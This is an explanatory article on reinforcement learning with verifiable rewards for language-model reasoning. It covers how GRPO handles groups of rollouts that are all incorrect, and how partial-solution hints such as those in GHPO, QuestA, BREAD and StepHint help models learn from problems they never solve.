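# Showing a model the answer when every attempt fails: answer-level hints in reinforcement learning for reasoning

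## Background: learning from checkable answers, and what an answer-level hint is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training updates the model's parameters to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so. If every attempt is wrong, there is no right attempt to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problem. One remedy is an answer-level hint, where the trainer puts the correct answer, or part of a worked solution, into the prompt so that some attempts come out right. Most of the technique's problems arise because the model has to work without the hint after training. Researchers have tried it mainly on models of roughly 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly on mathematics.

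### One training step

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Researchers had previously scored a model's text with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The Tulu team replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then showed how much a model could improve with such a simple signal. In the training run it describes, the model had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the code had to pass a set of test cases. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

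The correctness reward depends on the final answer alone. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, each new token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the reward is typically zero at every step except the last. So a rollout (one complete attempt) may run to thousands of tokens and receive a single 0 or 1. A rollout that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same 1 as a sound one, which matters a good deal when the answer is in the prompt.

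To turn these zeros and ones into an update, work on hints usually starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem, often 8 or 16, and the checker gives rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$. The advantage of that rollout is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

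the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the rollout carries the same advantage. A positive value pushes the probability of those tokens up, a negative value pushes it down. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO needs no such network, because the group supplies its own standard of comparison.

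Suppose 1 rollout out of 8 is correct. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each of the seven wrong ones gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. These figures use the standard deviation formula in *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which divides by the group size. Code that divides by 7 instead of 8 would give +2.47 and -0.35. On a problem of medium difficulty, where 4 of the 8 rollouts were correct, the advantages would be +1 and -1. A lone correct rollout therefore gets more than two and a half times the advantage of a correct rollout on the medium problem, so it matters more whether sound reasoning produced it.

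If all 8 rollouts are wrong, the average reward is 0, so every numerator and every advantage is also 0 (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). This is called an all-incorrect group. Eight correct rollouts also give advantages of 0, but the model probably has little left to learn from that problem. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, trains only on groups that contain both right and wrong rollouts, and it samples extra problems to replace the other groups. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), it does this because groups with zero advantage shrink the gradient of the whole batch and make it more sensitive to noise. Filtering prevents this, but it also discards the hardest problems, which are the ones hints are meant for.

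An all-incorrect group does not prove that a problem is beyond the model. The usual measure of what a model can reach with repeated tries is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. For a group of 8, pass@8 is simply the probability that the group is not all-incorrect. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): sample $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

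$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is one minus the share of $k$-attempt subsets that contain no success. With 16 attempts and 1 success, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.5. The tempting shortcut, $1-(15/16)^8$, gives 0.40, and on average the shortcut comes out too low. The estimator assumes independent draws from the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so attempts made with a hint cannot go into the same count as attempts made without one.

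A model can solve many more problems when it gets many attempts at each one. Chen and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH 500, a standard set of competition problems, before training it themselves. It solved 34.4% of the problems with one attempt and 96.4% with 1,024. They treat the second figure, called pass@1024, as a practical ceiling on the model's ability. This is more reasonable for open-ended answers than for multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would almost certainly produce the right letter at least once in 1,024 attempts.

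### Importance ratios, clipping and off-policy data

Trainers often sample a large batch of rollouts and then make several updates from it. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches, so by the last mini-batch the model was no longer quite the one that had written the text. The importance ratio measures this drift for each token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p^{\text{now}}_{i,t}}{p^{\text{then}}_{i,t}}.$$

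Here $p^{\text{now}}_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model with its current parameters $\theta$ gives to token number $t$ of rollout $i$, given the problem and everything before that token in the rollout. $p^{\text{then}}_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model gave the same token at sampling time. A token that had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it and has 0.13 now has a ratio of 1.3. From the ratio and the advantage, GRPO computes a score for each token:

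$$s_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big).$$

It then adjusts $\theta$ to maximize $J$, the average of these scores over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group, then over the problems. The clip function keeps a ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ unchanged and replaces any other ratio with the nearer bound. The original version in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, but many later papers drop this penalty. With the penalty, an all-incorrect group can still change the model slightly, but the change carries no information about which answer is right.

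With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage raises $J$ until the token's ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that, the clipped term is constant and is the smaller of the two, so the token contributes no gradient. A token with a negative advantage likewise contributes no gradient once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping removes the gradient only when the ratio has moved in the direction the advantage favors. If a token with a positive advantage has become less probable, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the update can still raise the token's probability.

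*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced clipping and tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was -0.39, which was negative because of a very low score on one task. Language-model trainers have not settled on a single value of $\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues use 0.2 on the lower side and 0.28 on the upper, which gives the probabilities of unlikely tokens more room to rise. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in one stage of its training, which permits ratios up to 11 and effectively removes the lower bound, since a ratio cannot be negative. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens, while a high one may make training unstable.

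On-policy data is text that the current model sampled from the plain prompt. Everything else is off-policy, including solutions from another model or a textbook and rollouts that the model wrote after seeing a hint. Stale mini-batches are only mildly off-policy, and clipping is enough to handle them, but hints can produce a severe mismatch. For example, the token that begins the decisive step of a proof might have probability 0.5 when the model sees the solution and 0.001 when it doesn't. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a ratio of 0.002. A token's gradient scales with this ratio, so the update for that token almost vanishes.

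There is some evidence from outside the work on hints that fresh data matters. DeepSeekMath reports two runs that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions. One run used solutions sampled from the initial model, and the other used solutions sampled from the current model. The runs performed similarly early on, but the one with fresh samples did clearly better later, as the model moved away from its starting point.

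### Four hints for one problem

Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of hint and gave an example of each for the same word problem. In a condensed version of the problem, three teams have 72, 64 and 53 players. Each player in the first team receives 4 yellow balls and 6 of other colours, and each player in the other two teams receives 11 balls, none of them yellow. What percentage of all the balls are yellow? The table shows adapted versions of their hints, with the partial solution extended to about half of the full solution.

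| Hint | What it contains | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | The answer is 14.35%. | To earn the reward, only repeat the number |
| Explanation written from the answer | There are 72 × 4 = 288 yellow balls and 720 + 704 + 583 = 2,007 balls in all, and 288/2,007 is 14.35%, so the answer is right. | Nothing |
| First half of a solution | There are 72 × 4 = 288 yellow balls. The teams receive 720, 704 and 583 balls. | Add the totals and divide |
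| Abstract hint | Count the balls of the colour in question, count all the balls across the teams, and compare the two. | All of the arithmetic |

The bare answer, the explanation and the half solution are answer-level hints because each reveals the final answer or part of a reference solution, a correct worked solution available during training. The half solution is also what the rest of the literature would call a solution prefix, and its strength can be expressed as a percentage. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept the first 25% of the steps. The abstract hint is not an answer-level hint, though the difference is small on a problem this easy because the hint gives nearly the whole method and leaves out only the numbers.

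The hints also reached the model in different ways. The researchers put the bare answer in the prompt with the warning "Do not blindly accept it." To get the explanation, they gave a model the answer and asked why it was correct. They then replaced incorrect rollouts with the explanation, so the model trained on that text directly. They rank the explanation as less revealing than the bare answer even though it contains the answer and every step towards it, so the ranking makes sense only as a measure of how directly a hint states the answer.

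In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, Wang, Han and colleagues (October 2025, revised 2026) use the term "Answer-Hints" both for methods that replace a rollout in the group with a full reference solution and for methods that show the model part of a solution and let it continue. A person need not write the reference solutions; theirs came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model nine times the size of the largest one they trained. It wrote four solutions to each problem, and they kept only the problems where all four were correct, using the shortest solution as the reference.

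They call their abstract alternative a "Meta-Hint", and their printed example shows how hard it is to say what a hint contributed. The task is to find $a + b$, given that exactly 2,009 positive integers cannot be written as $ma + nb$, with $m$ and $n$ nonnegative integers, and that 1,776 is one of them. The Meta-Hint is the question of how many positive integers cannot be written that way. Without it, the model applied the correct formula, settled on one factorisation and wrongly answered 141. With it, the model listed the candidates, checked each against 1,776 and reached the correct answer, 133. Both attempts began with the formula that the hint points towards, but they differed in the later checking, which is not part of the hint.

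### Two forerunners

Showing a model the answer predates the name RLVR. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning for each question, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The loop stalled because failed questions gave no signal. For those questions, they marked the correct answer in the prompt, asked for reasoning that led to it, deleted the hint and trained on the result as if the model had found it unaided. They suggested viewing this as an off-policy estimate. Adding hints raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K, where the hinted solutions covered only 0.5% of the training set. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen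 and colleagues, 2024) used solution prefixes in a method called R3, drawing on reinforcement-learning work from 2017 and 2018. The model began near the end of a correct demonstration, was rewarded based on its final answer, and then started from earlier and earlier points until it had only the problem. Run strictly in stages, this only slightly beat ordinary reinforcement learning, possibly because the model overfitted to the easy late starts. Mixing all the starting points together worked better, and with Llama2-7B it beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points across eight reasoning tasks.

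## Check that all-incorrect groups are what holds training back

Preparing hints takes work, and a strong hint can do harm, so it is worth checking first whether all-incorrect groups are common and whether a simpler change would produce at least one correct attempt in them. An ordinary training run provides most of the numbers needed for this.

### How often a group teaches anything

Let $p$ be the chance that a single rollout solves a given problem. If the $G$ rollouts in a group are independent, all of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. In every other case the group holds both right and wrong rollouts, and GRPO has something to compare. The chance of such a mixed group is therefore

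$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate $p$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ | $G=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* and note that it is close to $Gp$ when $p$ is small. Doubling the group size then roughly doubles the chance of a mixed group, but with $p = 0.001$, going from 8 attempts to 16 only raises it from 0.8% to 1.6%. With groups of 8, such a problem produces a mixed group about once in 125 visits, and training may visit each problem only a handful of times. The chance of a mixed group is highest at $p = 0.5$, which is why some trainers adjust their hints to aim for 50% success.

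*DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) inverts the formula to find the success rate below which a problem is too hard for the model to learn much from. This threshold is $1-\tau^{1/G}$, where $\tau$ is the largest share of all-incorrect groups that the trainer will tolerate. For $\tau = 0.5$, the threshold is 8.3% with groups of 8 and 4.2% with groups of 16.

### Rarely solved or never solved

Even if the model solves a problem 31% of the time, all 8 attempts in a group will fail about once in every twenty visits to that problem. It takes 128 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 2.3%.

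In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on part of Open-R1, a large set of maths problems. It solved 26.5% of them with one attempt and 81.3% with 256. They conclude that the signal is missing because too few attempts are sampled. That seems right for most of these problems, but nearly a fifth still had no correct rollout after 256 attempts. The unsolved share was larger in *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), where Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced a correct rollout in 32 attempts for fewer than half of the 17,000 maths problems released with DAPO.

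A training run should therefore log the share of all-incorrect groups at each step and the share of problems that no rollout has solved so far. Imagine two training sets that both show 40% all-incorrect groups of 8. In set A, each rollout has a 10.8% chance of solving any given problem. In set B, 40% of the problems are impossible for the model and the rest are easy. If these success rates don't change, after five passes only 1% of set A remains unsolved, against 40% of set B. More rollouts would fix set A but not the impossible problems in set B.

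Liao and colleagues plotted this never-solved share during training on 64,000 maths problems, with 8 rollouts per problem at each visit. The curve can only fall, because a problem leaves the count for good at its first success. Even so, many problems stayed unsolved for a long stretch of training, especially with weaker models. The main runs used a sample of 15,000 problems, and the final shares differed enormously between models:

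| Model | Never solved by the untrained model | Never solved during plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 1.3% |

So hints could make sense for one model but not for another trained on the same data, and ordinary training can eliminate most all-incorrect groups without them.

Whether a problem counts as "never solved" also depends on how many times the model tried it. At 128 problems per step for 500 steps, each of the 15,000 problems comes up about 4.3 times, or about 34 rollouts for the Llama and Qwen2.5 models. A problem with a constant 1% success rate has a 71% chance of going unsolved in 34 rollouts. Llama's 40.2% therefore probably includes some problems that it can solve, but only rarely.

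The accuracy results support the same conclusion. Liao and colleagues' hints, which outline a plan without stating the answer, lowered the share of never-solved problems by 10.2 points for Llama but only 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B. Average maths accuracy was higher than with GRPO by 2.0 points for Llama and 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B. If the hints had helped only by making never-solved problems solvable, the difference between these gains should have been much larger. The hints applied to any all-incorrect group, so they may also have helped with problems the models rarely solved.

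### Problems that only look hard

Trainers cap the length of a rollout, and a rollout that hits the cap usually has no final answer to grade. Qu and colleagues let rollouts run for up to 32,000 tokens when they classified problems, to avoid mistaking problems with long solutions for hard ones. They found that problems that looked hard only because of truncation usually did not hold back training, because the model learned to shorten its reasoning. Truncation also adds noise to the rewards. In *DAPO*, leaving truncated rollouts out of the update raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36.

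Truncation may even have affected the most direct test of training on never-solved problems. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,500 problems that had gone unsolved throughout an earlier run, with 32 rollouts per problem. After 200 steps, the average over six maths benchmarks had risen from 53.3 to 54.1 without hints, and to between 54.9 and 57.1 with various hints. But they capped responses at 2,048 tokens. The untrained model averaged 65.8 with a cap of about 8,000, so it may have been able to solve some of the 4,500 problems with a higher cap.

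Faulty answers are another cause of all-incorrect groups. Before their experiments, Liao and colleagues removed about 30,000 of 94,000 problems because the checker rejected even the reference solution. Every attempt at such a problem will be marked incorrect, however good the model is.

### Does the all-incorrect share explain poor performance?

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, report a correlation of $r = -0.86$ between the share of problems whose rollouts all failed and relative test performance. They compared two versions of GRPO, one stronger than the other, at multiple checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Relative test performance is a version's test score divided by the better of the two versions' scores at the same checkpoint. The paper does not state how many checkpoints or which models the correlation is based on, though its other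 experiments use Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could appear even if all-incorrect groups did no harm. A weaker model fails more problems on every attempt and also scores lower on tests, so both numbers may reflect its ability. Whatever made one version stronger could also have changed both numbers. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so a plot with many points may provide little more evidence than one comparison between two runs.

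Changing the all-incorrect share and measuring the effect is more informative, and AERO, a method proposed by Zhang and colleagues, does this. It samples 8 rollouts per problem, then gives the all-incorrect groups a few more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the all-incorrect share was 26.1% under AERO and 33.6% under GRPO, and average accuracy was 34.5% under AERO and 34.0% under GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 17.8% against 24.4%, and accuracy was 48.0% against 46.9%. So cutting the share by roughly a quarter raised accuracy by about one point at most, and the smaller model's gain was well within noise ($p$-value 0.28). This isn't a clean test either, because AERO also discards many rollouts before the update, keeping about 4.6 per problem where GRPO keeps 16. That roughly halved the computation but may have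 lowered accuracy.

### Remedies that reveal nothing

Larger groups are the most direct remedy. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. Further training with 16 rollouts per problem made its maths results worse, but with 512 they kept improving. Smaller groups do damage, particularly to weak models. When Zhang and colleagues cut GRPO's groups from 16 to 5, the trained score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 21.2% to 5.6%, barely above the 3.4% it scored before training. But larger groups need more compute, since 512 rollouts is 32 times as many as 16. Even with 512, a problem with $p = 0.001$ gives a mixed group only 40% of the time, and a problem with $p = 0$ never gives one at any group size.

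DAPO drops uninformative groups, but this does not make the hard problems easier to solve. Dropping them did raise Qwen2.5-32B's AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of DAPO's changes, though this model is much larger than those in most hint experiments. DAPO's designers were mainly concerned about the growing number of all-correct groups. In Zhang and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter runs, 34.5% of DAPO's groups were all-incorrect, no better than with GRPO, and the two methods' accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that filtering held accuracy back after it peaked at around step 75.

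*Learning from Hard Prompts* also objects that filtering amplifies the penalty for wrong answers on hard problems much more than the reward for right ones. Most wrong rollouts on a hard problem are in all-incorrect groups, where their advantage is zero. Filtering removes those groups, so every remaining wrong rollout carries a penalty. By this measure, with $p = 0.01$ and groups of 8, the average penalty per wrong rollout grows about fifteenfold, while the average reward per right one hardly changes. This is less serious than it sounds, because filtering does not alter the groups it keeps, and the advantages within each group still add up to zero. The average penalty rises because it no longer includes the wrong rollouts with zero advantage.

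Adaptive sampling gives extra rollouts only to the problems that need them. Xiong and colleagues either keep sampling a problem until they have enough correct rollouts, or set its number of rollouts from a running estimate of its success rate. They report up to twice the speed of GRPO for the same total number of rollouts. They warn against setting the number from a small first batch, because a hard problem will usually have no successes in it and get dropped. Luo and colleagues smooth success rates over past visits to each problem for a similar reason.

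Extra attempts do not always help, however. In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave every all-incorrect group of 8 rollouts a second set of 8. Average accuracy rose from 34.8% to 36.5% for Qwen3-4B but fell from 44.0% to 41.7% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the number of unsolved problems stopped falling after about 150 of 500 steps under GRPO, and the extra rollouts did not restart the decline.

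Some methods change the training objective instead. AERO treats an all-incorrect group of 8 as if its success rate were 10%, so every rollout gets a negative advantage. The resulting update pushes the model away from what it tried but contains no information about what would work. The number of zero-advantage groups would fall even if the model still failed every attempt, so it is better to count all-incorrect groups from the raw rewards. Qu and colleagues tried rewarding entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, but entropy grew out of control and the share of solvable problems stayed close to that of ordinary training. Training directly for pass@k did worse than ordinary training.

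### Mixing in easier problems

Easier problems can rescue a model that never succeeds, at least on the right kind of task. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a list of connections in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never solved it. They tried four methods:

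- Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO, which scores each reasoning step by sampling continuations from before and after it.
- Progress rewards, which score steps by how much they improve another model's chance of finishing.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which rewards getting at least one success in several attempts.

All four methods stayed at zero on the hard version. They did learn a small version with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with about 20% success, so the implementations worked. VinePPO failed on the hard version because every continuation it sampled also failed, which gave all the steps the same score. Progress rewards gave steps different scores, but failed even when the other model could solve the hard task 65% or 85% of the time. The trained model often ended up repeating characters or words.

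Adding an equal number of problems with five branches of five nodes let plain Dr. GRPO learn the hard task. Easier problems, with only two branches or with branches two nodes long, did not help. With two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. With two-node branches, it could look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. A mixture of all these sizes worked, so it was not necessary to know the right difficulty in advance.

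Qu and colleagues found nearly the opposite on maths. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time. With the mixture, the model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off at a lower success rate than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Adding problems with a 60% success rate was worse still. They attribute this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving the model on problems where it already earns reward, at the expense of problems where it earns none.

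These results are compatible if the benefit of easy problems depends on whether they exercise the skill that the hard ones need. In the network task, one search procedure works at every size, and a model trained only on the five-by-five version solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten problems. But two competition problems may have very little in common. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether their result extends to mathematics or code.

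### When to try a hint

A reasonable rule is to train without hints until the never-solved share stops falling, and then work through the remaining problems in this order:

1. Remove problems whose reference solution the checker rejects. Where rollouts hit the length cap, raise the cap or ask for shorter reasoning.
2. Sample each unsolved problem about 128 times from the plain prompt. If the model ever succeeds, try a larger or adaptive rollout budget first. At a 1% success rate this takes 100 rollouts per success on average, so a solution prefix may turn out cheaper.
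3. If the task comes in smaller versions that need the same skill, add a range of them.
4. If many problems are still unsolved, try hints on those problems, alongside a control run that gets the same amount of computation and no hints. Compare the two runs on new problems, with no hints in the prompt.

Sampling 128 rollouts per problem suits a run that visits each problem five times with groups of 8. Such a run generates 40 rollouts per problem, so a problem needs a success rate of about 2.5% to yield one correct rollout on average. A problem that fails all 128 times probably has a lower success rate than that.

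## Put part of the solution in the prompt: the procedure and what it gains

When some problems remain unsolved, the trainer can show the model the beginning of a reference solution and let it write the rest. Maths datasets often include worked solutions, but ordinary RLVR uses only the final answers, so material for hints is usually already available.

### The rescue procedure

Most methods that give hints during training are variations on this routine:

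1. Sample a group of rollouts, say 8, from the plain prompt.
2. Check the answers. If at least one is correct, treat the group as GRPO normally would.
3. If all 8 are wrong, add a hint to the prompt, such as the first quarter of the reference solution.
4. Sample a second group from the hinted prompt.
5. If the second group has both right and wrong rollouts, compute the advantages and update the model. Otherwise change the length of the hint, or leave the problem for a later visit.
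6. Evaluate the model on new problems, without hints.

Adding hints raises the training reward immediately because hinted problems are easier. This increase doesn't measure how well the model solves problems without hints, so only the last step can show whether it has learned to solve them unaided.

*Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an early form of this routine, which samples $k$ plain rollouts and, if they all fail, $k$ guided ones. *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text Debiased Hint GRPO* (2025) applies the same idea to models that take images as well as text.

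Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *GHPO*, used solution prefixes and lengthened them in stages. When all 8 plain rollouts on a problem fail, the prompt gets the first 25% of the solution in the first stage of training, 50% in the second and 75% in the third. A problem that the model solves at least once unaided keeps its plain prompt. They gave no hints for the first 20 steps, because a model new to the task often puts its answer in the wrong format, and easy problems would look hard when the checker rejected those answers.

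A more recent design, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), spreads the routine over several passes through the data. The first pass has no hints. If a problem goes unsolved, the model tries it again on the next pass, both without a hint and with the first $1/N$ of the solution as a hint. The trainer keeps a hinted attempt only if it scores higher than every unhinted attempt from the same pass. With rewards of 0 and 1, a hinted success therefore counts only while all the unhinted attempts still fail.

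### Preparing the hints in advance

The alternative is to write the hints into the dataset before training starts. *QuestA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with OpenR1-Math-220K, a set of 220,000 maths problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Each solution has long exploratory reasoning followed by a short write-up. QuestA takes the first part of the write-up, measured in tokens, and places it after the problem under the heading "Hint: Partial Solution".

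To find hard problems, they had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each one 8 times and kept the 26,000 that it solved at most once. They then added the hints, had the model they were about to train attempt each hinted problem 8 times, and kept the problems it solved at most 4 times. Training began with hints containing 50% of the write-up and moved to 25%, and they filtered the problems again when they made the switch.

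This is easy to add to an existing system because only the prompts change. It also avoids running a plain group on a problem just to find out that the model can't solve it. But the labels go out of date. Liu, Gong and colleagues object that a problem too hard for the model at the start may become easy after several updates, and a permanent hint then keeps the model from solving it unaided. QuestA's second round of filtering corrects for this only once.

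GHPO's experiments include a version with fixed hints, which averaged 42.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 44.2% for GHPO. The fixed version always showed half the solution and trained on easier problems first. The 2-point difference could therefore come from the amount of the solution shown, the order of the problems, or GHPO's use of hints only on demand.

### How much of the solution to show

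QuestA's appendix has the most useful data on the length of a prefix. Li and colleagues gave OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, the main model they went on to train, 8 attempts at each of the 26,000 problems, with four amounts of help. Grouping their counts by whether a set of 8 would teach GRPO anything gives this table:

| Share of write-up shown | All 8 wrong | Mixed | All 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,812 | 15,838 | 6,391 |
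| 10% | 3,589 | 15,946 | 6,506 |
| 25% | 3,155 | 15,727 | 7,159 |
| 50% | 143 | 8,157 | 17,741 |

The first row shows that most of these problems were within Nemotron's reach. They had been selected using a weaker model, and Nemotron failed all 8 attempts on only 15% of them. Showing half of the write-up eliminated nearly all of those failures, but it also roughly halved the number of mixed groups, because so many problems became too easy. If every problem got a 50% hint, GRPO would have fewer mixed groups to learn from than with no hints. This is a good reason to reserve hints for problems that need them, and it explains the second filter. By these counts, only 1,853 problems would have passed that filter with a 50% hint.

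A 25% hint, however, did little. *KnowRL* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual problems from the QuestA data and found that accuracy usually stayed flat as the prefix grew, then jumped once a key segment appeared. QuestA's printed example shows what such a segment can contain. The task is to find every possible value of $f(1000)$ for a function that satisfies a complicated equation. The hint includes the facts that applying $f$ twice returns the original number, that $f$ leaves odd numbers unchanged, and that it either leaves an even number unchanged or swaps it with another even number. The model only has to conclude that $f(1000)$ can be any positive even number.

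Since the key segment comes at a different point in each solution, no single percentage suits every problem. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a suitable length whenever all the plain rollouts fail. It cuts the solution into ten pieces and starts by showing the first five. If all 8 rollouts fail, it tries a longer prefix, and if all 8 succeed, a shorter one. Each new length is halfway between the longest prefix known to be too short and the shortest known to be too long. The search stops at the first group with both successes and failures. For example, if five pieces produce no successes and seven produce only successes, the next attempt uses six.

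Such a search needs up to about four extra groups, or 32 more rollouts, per problem. It also relies on longer prefixes making success more likely, which was true on average in a test of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 200 problems with prefixes of different lengths. But if adding a single piece takes a problem from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, there may be no length that reliably gives a mixed group.

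*StepHint* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by using several hint lengths at once. It cuts each solution into four steps and forms three hints, containing the first one, two and three steps. Each problem's group has 12 members: two rollouts from each hint, five from the plain prompt, and the reference solution itself. Because the reference solution is always correct, no group can be all-incorrect. The drawback is that problems the model could already solve get hints too.

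StepHint also tries to avoid cutting a solution in the middle of a thought. Reasoning models produce a special token when they finish thinking, and StepHint uses a separate 32-billion-parameter model to compute the probability of that token at every point in the solution. A position can serve as a boundary if this probability is higher there than one token later. StepHint then picks boundaries at random from these positions, keeping each step at least an eighth of the solution long. It does all of this once, before training.

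### Why a prefix speeds up learning

If a solution has two steps and the model gets each right 1 time in 100, it completes both about once in 10,000 attempts. When the trainer supplies the first step, the model needs only about 100 attempts to find the second. Once it has learned the second step, its success rate on the problem without the hint is about 1 in 100, and the chance that a group of 8 attempts contains a success rises from 0.08% to about 8%. Ordinary training can then improve the first step.

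*BREAD* extends the argument to $T$ steps that each succeed with probability $\epsilon$. An attempt from the start succeeds with probability $\epsilon^T$, which rises to $\epsilon^\tau$ when only $\tau$ steps are left. If the model learns the last step first, then the last two, and so on back to the start, each stage takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ attempts. With five steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 50 attempts instead of 100,000. R3's reverse curriculum uses the same idea.

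Li and colleagues turn the two-step example into a pair of theorems. For a small probability $\delta$, they define the model's capacity set for a problem as the smallest set of outputs whose probabilities add up to at least $1-\delta$. The first theorem makes two assumptions:

- For every training problem, no correct solution is in the capacity set.
- The algorithm leaves the model unchanged unless at least one rollout earns a reward.

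Then, after about $1/\delta$ samples in total, there is a constant probability that training has not changed the model. The chance of a correct solution is at most $\delta$ per attempt, so $N$ attempts all fail with probability at least $(1-\delta)^N$. With $\delta = 1/10{,}000$ and 10,000 samples, this bound is about 37%. The theorem covers both impossible problems and problems that the model solves once in 20,000 attempts, so a problem "outside the capacity set" may still be solvable.

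The second theorem concerns training with hints. It uses a larger probability $\delta'$, close to $\sqrt{\delta}$, and assumes that every problem has a hint with two properties:

- Given only the problem, the model would write the hint itself with probability at least $\delta'$.
- Given the problem and the hint, it would complete a correct solution with probability at least $\delta'$.

Under these assumptions, some reinforcement-learning algorithm can reach an average success rate of at least 99% on the training problems, with high probability, using on the order of $1/\delta'$ samples per problem. The number of samples needed per problem therefore falls from about $1/\delta$ to roughly the square root of that, as in the example with 10,000 and 100 attempts.

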